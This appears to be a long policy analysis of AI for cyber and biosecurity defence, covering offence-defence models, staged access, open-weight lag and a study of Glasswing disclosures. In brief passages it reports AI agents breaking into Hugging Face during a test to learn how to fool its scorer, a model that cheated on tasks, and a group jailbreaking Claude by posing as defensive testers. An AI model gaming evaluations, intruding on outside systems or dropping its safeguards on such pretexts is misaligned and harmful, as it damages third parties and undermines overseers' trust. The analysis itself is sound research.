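They also claim that people can usually speed up a good application on their own, whereas delaying a bad one more often takes consensus. If one investor refuses to fund a dangerous product, another can fund it instead. A group that wants a better tool for tracking epidemics can build one, and few people will object. Sandberg similarly describes the unilateralist's curse turning into a blessing. If 20 funders each have only a 10% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one of them supports it is 88%.

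A bad project that looks protective will probably get funded too if each of the 20 funders has a 10% chance of being fooled by it, since only one of them has to fund it. Letting funders act alone is therefore an advantage for uses that are easy to evaluate, such as repairing a widely used program. Automated safety research is harder to evaluate, so a funder considering it should first consult people who expect it to do harm.

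### Could safety make the eventual disaster worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a more radical objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her means she will probably die rather than break a few bones.

Their argument about AI has the same form. It assumes that a failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will occur. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens. Since nobody should do what they expect to make things worse, nobody should provide the safety measures. They find this conclusion highly implausible themselves, and challenge readers to say which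 step is wrong.

Good safety measures might prevent the failure altogether, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would then have to improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a safety measure AI is certain to fail early and do 10 units of harm, while with the measure any failure comes late and does 100. The measure is worth having if it cuts the chance of failure to 5%, because expected harm is then 5 units. If it cuts the chance only to 50%, expected harm is 50 units, five times the harm without the measure.

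They give three reasons for expecting the bad case. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Getting close to perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, which random destruction doesn't. And even if AI helps protection and harm equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, so harm will sometimes exceed protection.

Another answer is to limit the harm when AI fails, as a net under the climber would. The authors do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they warn that such measures can change when failures happen. Suppose the harm equals the square of the year in which AI fails, so that a failure in year 3 does 9 units of harm. If a measure makes the failure equally likely to come in year 1 or year 5, the average date is still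 year 3, but the average harm rises to (1 + 25) / 2, or 13 units.

The weakest part of the argument is its focus on the first failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but an AI developer that has an accident keeps its models and knowledge and can carry on from where it stopped. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was nowhere near a failure by the paper's definition, but it did not force anyone to start over. Withholding safety measures might therefore add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

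The paper discusses a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack to succeed is a bigger one, but it is still clearly the right thing to do. The paper argues that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain, and an early one might make people more careful. That could happen, but relying on it means accepting at least 10,000 deaths in the hope of a good political reaction.

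The argument is more convincing when applied to particular measures. A safeguard classifier can allow a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Repairing a hospital's software, by contrast, protects the hospital no matter who attacks it and does little to make AI more powerful. So before funding a protective use, it is worth asking whether it will lead developers to go faster.

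### False reassurance and the sellers' interests

Cappelen and colleagues mention that developers might go faster if AI seems safe, because it will attract more money. Voters and officials may also become less cautious. A minister who hears that AI now screens orders for dangerous DNA may drop a plan to license the laboratories that place the orders. In the timing example, if the protection comes three months sooner but complacency doubles the monthly risk to 4%, the chance of disaster is 11.5%, so the earlier protection brings no benefit.

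Khlaaf and West (2025) describe something similar in military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering and loosened their meaning, so that systems which would fail the established standards appear safe. Nuclear engineers in the Cold War had to work to explicit limits. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed that nuclear power should add at most about one death a year per 10,000 people. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

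The best way to prevent false reassurance is to publish the harm that remains. A minister who reads "This system blocks 90% of dangerous orders" may relax more than one who reads "one dangerous order in ten still gets through", though the two statements are equivalent. It would be perverse to keep a working protection off the market because people might overrate it, but funders could require the second wording.

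The companies that train frontier models also sell protection against them, so they have reasons to exaggerate both the danger and how well the protection works. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability helps to justify further investment. The Los Angeles Times's *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that some critics have dismissed the industry's warnings as hype. It also quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic and wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

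Somebody other than the seller should judge whether a protective product works, although the seller's financial interest doesn't prove that it fails. Anthropic has promised a team of outside evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times. This should make it harder for the company to misreport its own safety practices, but the evaluators won't necessarily measure whether its protective products reduce harm elsewhere. Customers are in a better position to do that. A separate Forethought note suggests that governments offer prizes, or promise in advance to buy AI with specified abilities, which would let the buyer set the test.

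### Resilience without superintelligence

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry about losing control of the world to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share that worry but reach many of the same recommendations. They expect AI to be a "normal" technology like electricity, with enormous effects that arrive gradually and leave people in control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research may show the risk to be zero.

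Their case for protection starts from the limits of training models to refuse. Suppose a criminal wants to trick one employee of a large company. He asks a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model has no way to tell whether the email is for fraud or advertising. The main defences therefore have to be "downstream", at the point of attack: email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. Their approach to biological weapons would be to concentrate on the point at which someone tries to buy the materials. They also want defenders to have powerful AI to strengthen such defences, which work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

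They call the general policy *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and sort its measures into four groups:

- strengthening society broadly, for example by protecting the free press;
- building the knowledge and institutions that good defence needs, such as technical expertise in government;
- direct defensive measures, such as early warning systems and incentives for software developers to use AI for defence;
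- spreading AI and control over it more widely, for example by releasing models openly.

They expect the first three groups to help no matter what happens with AI, and call them "no regret" policies. They admit that the last group could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever emerged.

This is a valuable addition to the argument because people who think existential risk is nonsense can still accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to base an estimate on, so they would presumably object to the 2% in the timing example. But a shorter period without protection is better at any constant monthly risk above zero. The exact figure matters mainly for deciding how much to spend on shortening that period.

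Their confidence about misalignment now looks less justified. They argued that a system that pursued its instructions destructively would fail early tests, and that its developer would then redesign it. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but they harmed Hugging Face in the process. According to Down To Earth, they broke in mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. This was a long way from a catastrophe, but it shows that even testing can hurt outsiders. Downstream defences would help here too, since they make a company harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI system that has escaped someone else's test.

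### Slowing down at the same time

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He did not ask for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with other governments. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself.

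The plan partly confirms the claim that delay needs consensus. American companies may need exemptions from competition law before they can agree on limits, and Amodei doesn't want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States. But Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised to do the same, so companies can also make some preparations for slowing down without consensus.

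In the timing example, delaying the threat by three months reduces the chance of disaster to 5.9%, and so does getting the protection three months sooner. Doing both closes the gap, which suggests that the two strategies complement each other. But a general slowdown narrows the gap only if it delays the threat by more than it delays the protection. If defenders need the same new model that criminals are waiting for, holding it back for three months delays both and leaves the gap at six months.

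There are two ways to arrange that. One is to do the protective work with existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. The other is to slow down selectively. The Forethought note proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research. Companies could still develop everything else, and governments would subsidise the most helpful capabilities, such as forecasting and policy advice. Companies and other countries would have less reason to resist this than a blanket ban. The note acknowledges that the proposal would fail if outsiders could easily modify a permitted model into a prohibited one.

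Protective uses could also make a slowdown easier to agree on. Rivals who don't trust each other might accept limits if AI could verify that everyone was keeping them, and better security would stop a thief from gaining what the others had agreed to delay. Amodei sees AI as part of the answer, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make, including what they use AI systems for.

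Slowing down AI development and speeding up protection compete for money, staff and political attention. Forethought includes both in its portfolio but considers slowing down less promising and less neglected, partly because delaying other people's work makes enemies. Since Forethought published that view in March 2025, the heads of two leading AI companies have endorsed slowing down, so it may now meet less political opposition.

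The sharpest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit the number of organisations that have it, because such limits leave everyone relying on a few models, and a flaw in one exposes every product built on it. They want governments to promote competition and open models cautiously, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But although a government can stop subsidising open models, nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

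## When the same AI helps both attackers and defenders

How much it matters who has a powerful model depends partly on whether the model is more useful for attacking or for defending. Scholars of war use the term *offence-defence balance* for how far a technology lowers the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a traditional measure of it. If a state has to spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio favours the defender.

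People also use the term to mean how much damage an attack does or how easily one side can coerce the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists these meanings and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. That seems right for people deciding what to fund, who mostly need to know what moves the balance.

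### What favours each side

Software defenders can see their own code and systems. Attackers often have to work from outside, where every extra barrier makes them spend more time, computing power and money, as the computer scientist Ning Zhang told his university, WashU. A single fix can also protect everyone who uses the program.

Publishing information about a system can help its defenders too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers repair the ones they hear about. Swire contrasted this with a minefield, where an army that published a map of its mines would learn very little in return.

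But an attacker needs only one opening, while the defender has to close all of them. Attackers also avoid most of the delays that defenders face. A maintainer has to check that a patch doesn't break anything else, and then users have to install it. An attacker can use an exploit that works one time in five and try again when it fails.

Even a patch can help attackers, because comparing the program before and after it shows where the flaw was. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, the model it lent to defenders under Project Glasswing, could do it. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, the model turned eight into working exploits by itself. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

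The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar test on GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It told the model which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the code changes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published since that version's release. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each time, it built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000, so a developer's practices seem to matter a great deal. Epoch wants developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

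The balance between attackers and defenders differs between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Having a better model doesn't necessarily help the defender in that field. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a model very good at predicting protein behaviour may still not find a cure for a toxic agent someone designed with a weaker model.

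### What happens when both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. In their hypothetical example, a wall along half of a country's border does little because an attacker can go round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany avoided the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border, by invading where the line stopped. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

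Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the average number that only the attacker has found is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker has 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker until both sides find half of the flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

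Tools that find flaws automatically act like extra investment by both sides, so this model predicts that they will make things worse before they make them better. The improvement also requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Even in the short run, though, if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws. This helps the defender because the attacker is no longer the only one who knows about them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern of getting worse before getting better may apply to defence against drone swarms, but probably not to missile defence.

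The simple model leaves out time. It treats a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, even if the attacker found it a month earlier and has already used it. It also treats finding a flaw as equivalent to repairing it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests that the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### A race for one flaw

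An invented model that includes time gives a less comforting result. Suppose a program has one flaw that nobody knows about. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per month and defenders at a rate of *d*, which means that each side has a constant small chance of finding it in any short period. After the defenders find it, the repair takes *T* months to reach users, and the attackers can keep looking during that time.

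The defenders find the flaw first with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*). The attackers then fail to find it for another *T* months with probability e^(−*aT*). Multiplying these gives the chance that the repair arrives in time, so the chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is

1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] · e^(−*aT*)

If attackers have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each month, defenders have a 2% chance, and a repair takes one month, defenders find the flaw first in about two-thirds of cases. Attackers then have a 1% chance of finding it during the month of repair. The repair therefore arrives in time in about 66% of cases, and in the other 34% attackers find the flaw before defenders have repaired it.

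Now suppose a new AI tool makes searching ten times faster. The table shows how the attackers' chance of winning depends on who gets the tool and when.

| Who has the tool | Repair takes 1 month | Repair takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | 37% |
| Both sides at once | 40% | 63% |
| Defenders now, attackers 4 months later | 21% | 48% |
| Defenders now, attackers 7 months later | 14% | 32% |
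| Defenders only | 6% | 10% |

Giving both sides the tool at once helps the attackers, even though it speeds up both sides equally. The defenders still find the flaw first two times in three, but each month of waiting for the repair is now ten times as risky. If the repair takes six months, the attackers' chance of finding the flaw before it is repaired rises from 37% to 63%.

The model is crude. In reality, some flaws are much easier to find than others, and programmers keep adding new ones. The repair period is also more dangerous than the formula implies, because users install a patch on different days and publishing it gives attackers a strong hint about the flaw. On the other hand, many attacks need several flaws in a row, so repairing one can stop the whole attack, and an attacker who finds a flaw may still fail to do harm with it. The percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts, but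 they show why defenders need both lead time and fast repairs.

*Lead time* is the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. It helps much less when repairs are slow. If repairs take one month, a four-month lead cuts the attackers' chance from 40% to 21%, and a seven-month lead cuts it to 14%. If repairs take six months, even a seven-month lead leaves it at 32%, only slightly below where it was before anybody had the tool.

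Faster repairs help even when defenders have no lead. If AI speeds up the repair tenfold as well, so that it takes three days, the attackers' chance falls back from 40% to 34%. Faster repairs alone can't bring it below a third, because attackers who search half as fast as defenders will still find a third of the flaws first. Only a lead or a lasting advantage in searching can lower that share.

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to find and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also wants them to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that the advice wasn't new but said it had become more urgent.

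### How staged access works

Staged access is an attempt to create lead time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing admitted only a small group of selected organisations. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which began a month or two later, admits more people but gives them different permissions. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully gated.

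To get access, individuals can verify their identity, organisations can apply on behalf of their staff, and security companies can apply to a partner programme, according to *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* by the security practitioner jakubfras. In August 2026 OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as handling requests that ordinary models often refuse, such as writing exploits.

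OpenAI trained even the specialised model to refuse especially risky requests, and customers can't use it to look for weak points in systems in live use, SiliconANGLE reports. The second restriction protects outsiders if a criminal passes the vetting, but it also stops an honest company from testing its own live systems with it. By November OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it again limited to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

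The tiers let a developer match the checks to the danger. Someone who wants to scan their own code for flaws needs far less scrutiny than someone who wants working exploits. But each extra customer adds an account that a thief can take over, so admitting more defenders also makes the lead less secure.

### How long the lead lasts

A developer's lead ends when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. This will most likely be an *open-weight* model, whose weights anybody can download, run and modify. Its developer can't monitor or ban users, and they can remove its safeguards.

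*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

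AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks, since it has fewer simulated networks to test on. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, costing $6.12 on a task that cost $15.17 with the comparable closed model.

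AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the big jumps closed models made in April 2026. The open model GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview, a closed model, on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for part of Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by the beginning of October, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability.

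Other tests show a larger remaining gap. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 realistic attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, couldn't take full control of its target on any of 41 exploit-writing tasks in July, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

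Defenders' lead can be shorter than the lag between closed and open models, because criminals needn't wait for an open model if they can misuse a closed one. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude it was doing defensive security tests, and had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Defenders get the full lag only if the developer withholds the dangerous ability from the public or its safeguards hold. They also lose part of their lead if the developer takes weeks to vet them.

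Meanwhile, closed models have improved. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed attempt, and a typical attempt by the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But if downloadable models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, people will probably be able to download models with similar ability by the middle of 2027.

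### Staged or open release

Withholding a model has drawbacks, and open-weight models have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending its code or patient data to another company, and nobody can withdraw the model. AISI recognises these benefits and relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

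The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the warnings about open models were exaggerated. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had come out as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had similar ability, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page, so finding a flaw is only one step towards harm.

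He is right that harm takes several steps, but a month without disasters after GLM-5.3's release doesn't show that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been harmless. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using comparable models for months, a lead they would not have had if Mythos had been released openly in April. If defenders used that lead well, one would expect no disasters after GLM-5.3's release.

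An open release is also permanent. Closed models aren't secure either, and The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two of them. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness when somebody reports it. That is a good reason to start with staged access when a model can find many unrepaired flaws.

The case for restricting a model weakens once attackers can download an equally capable one, because the restriction then mostly hinders honest defenders. Staged access should therefore have an end date, or at least a regular review against the best open models. Developers of open models can stage access too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments before it published the weights.

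### Organisations too poor or slow to benefit

Lead time helps only defenders who can use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

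Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Suppose a break-in at a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of a hacker's work and brings in $2,000 on average. Nobody would bother to attack it. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the clinic becomes a target even though its defences haven't changed.

This is also their objection to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to the whole economy. More investment on both sides may eventually favour defence, but only if defenders invest, and Murphy and Stone expect many companies to wait until they have suffered serious damage. Even matching today's best defenders won't be enough for these companies, since AI lets attackers build exploits sooner. In the race model, such companies are in the right-hand column, with repairs that take six months or longer.

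Giving the clinic access to a frontier model would probably achieve little if nobody there has time to act on what it finds. Fixing the programs the clinic already uses and installing the updates automatically would help more. OpenAI's partner programme follows a similar idea. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that OpenAI was bringing its models into security products and services that organisations already rely on. This could reach people who would never apply for Daybreak, but the announcement comes from the seller and doesn't show that small organisations have become safer.

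Shared repairs also don't cover software written for a single organisation. That organisation has to pay for its own repairs or take the system offline. If it does neither, the harm may fall on its patients or customers, which is one reason to consider legal duties to patch.

### Countries that can lose access

Governments can also end a defender's access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

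A country that builds its defences around somebody else's staged access could lose the tool while attackers keep theirs, a risk that the race model doesn't include. With the invented figures, the country would then search at the old rate of 0.02 while attackers searched at the new rate of 0.1, and it would lose the race 85% of the time, even with one-month repairs.

Most countries can't realistically train their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. They instead recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, computing capacity shared between neighbouring countries, and open-weight models as a backup.

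The last of these creates a conflict. Open weights are dangerous in criminals' hands because nobody can take them back, and a small country wants them for the same reason. A producer country that wants fewer open-weight releases should therefore offer its allies something dependable in return, such as a promise of several months' notice before it cuts off access. Woodward and Rogoyski think this exposure is still mostly a future problem. Basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins, and a government can patch its hospitals' computers and change their default passwords without any other country's permission.

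## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone finds it, proves that it is real, repairs it and releases the repair, and everyone who uses the program installs it. AI has sped up the early steps far more than the late ones. By November 2026, two outsiders had counted the results of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and reached almost opposite conclusions about whether it was working.

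### From source code to installed patch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. One was in PostgreSQL, a free database program. A computer that connects to a PostgreSQL server can ask for either of two kinds of encryption. If the server refuses one kind, the function that handles the request calls itself to read the next request, but it doesn't record whether it has already refused the other kind. Someone who hasn't logged in can therefore alternate between the two requests and keep the function calling itself. Each call uses more memory, so the process will eventually crash.

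To find a flaw like this, a programmer has to read the code and guess what could go wrong. Language models are now good at both. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, has listed their advantages over older scanning programs. For example, they can detect when code does not do what its comment describes or breaks the published rules of an internet protocol, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

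The next step is to trigger the flaw. This is easy when a successful attack crashes the program, because a model can write a small test client, run it against a spare server and check whether the server crashes. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that AI developers have concentrated on memory-safety flaws for this reason. These flaws, such as Heartbleed, let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, and an automatic checker can confirm many of them. An automatic checker can't confirm that a web page should have asked for a password, because that depends on what the page's designers intended.

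One mistake can cause several different crashes, so somebody then has to remove the duplicates, which is difficult. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026 after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of others it had reported.

People still do much of the checking before a report goes out. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Claude's severity ratings agreed with the firms' in 88% of the cases Anthropic compared. Its critical ratings were less reliable, and the firms downgraded 132 of the 302.

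The report then goes to the maintainers, who have to decide whether they agree. AI can draft a patch, but Stenberg finds that these drafts are often incomplete and that a developer has to check and adjust them. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes the rest of his work: he verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes the patch, works out when the mistake entered the code, writes a detailed advisory, and discusses it all with the person who reported it.

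Maintainers usually collect several repairs into one release. Rushing a release disrupts other work, but they will do it for a serious flaw. In October 2026, Stenberg and his colleagues released a version of curl a few weeks early to fix one significant vulnerability, and included fixes for 21 less serious ones.

Users still have to install the new version. Anthropic explained in May that, to give them time, whoever finds a flaw by convention keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. AI does little to speed up installation, which depends on the habits of millions of computer owners.

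The US defence research agency DARPA had already tested how much of the earlier work a machine could do alone. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered programs that had to find and repair, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source code. Together, the programs found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the code. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The result was impressive, but the organisers could score the answers automatically because they knew which flaws they had planted, and a maintainer has no such list to check against.

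### Thirteen large vendors

Glasswing started on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. IBM announced in May that it had joined. These organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview on their own software and on open-source programs. In a November 2026 preprint, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London examined what the thirteen disclosed before and after they got the model.

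He collected 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have a CVE entry, and those 720 appear only in China's national database. For each vulnerability, he recorded the affected firm, the date and the severity. He also recorded who found it, if any source named a finder, and whether anyone had reported an attack that used it.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have misled him, because everybody's AI tools were improving. He needed firms that could not get Mythos, and Chinese firms were the best candidates. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, and it kept them out when it admitted about 150 more organisations in June. So Mosk compared the thirteen with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, in a *difference-in-differences* design. This takes the change at the firms with access and subtracts the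 change at the firms without it. His equation is roughly

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm effect allows for the fact that Microsoft always discloses more than Lenovo. The month effect allows for anything that affects every firm at the same time. "Access" is 1 if the firm has Mythos and 0 if it doesn't, so β measures the extra growth at firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, or about 36 more per firm per month on top of the usual 29.

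High-impact vulnerabilities rose the most, to about two and a half times their expected number. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as those that a crash can reveal. The extra flaws don't seem to have come from a backlog, since the typical time between a flaw receiving its CVE number and becoming public fell from 75 days before access to 22 days afterwards.

Mosk also checked whether repairs slowed down. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' reports to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing vendors took no longer than before to ship fixes, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, passed on the fixes as quickly as they used to.

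That is good news, but Mosk's data cover only flaws that vendors had repaired and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to disclose the flaws they found in one month, so his data may omit a large backlog.

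### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

After the launch, the share of the thirteen firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell relative to the Chinese firms, even though publishing more flaws could have given attackers more to work with. The share was 1.4% before the launch, and the relative fall was 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Most of the fall was in zero-days.

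The number of exploited flaws did not change, though. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk compared them with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and SAP, because too few exploited flaws from Chinese firms were available.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall even if the number they use stays the same. If a firm discloses 300 flaws and attackers use six, the share is 2%. If AI then finds another 300 that no attacker was using, the share drops to 1%, although attackers are doing as much damage as before. Mosk gives the same explanation. He also calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established", because only thirteen firms had access.

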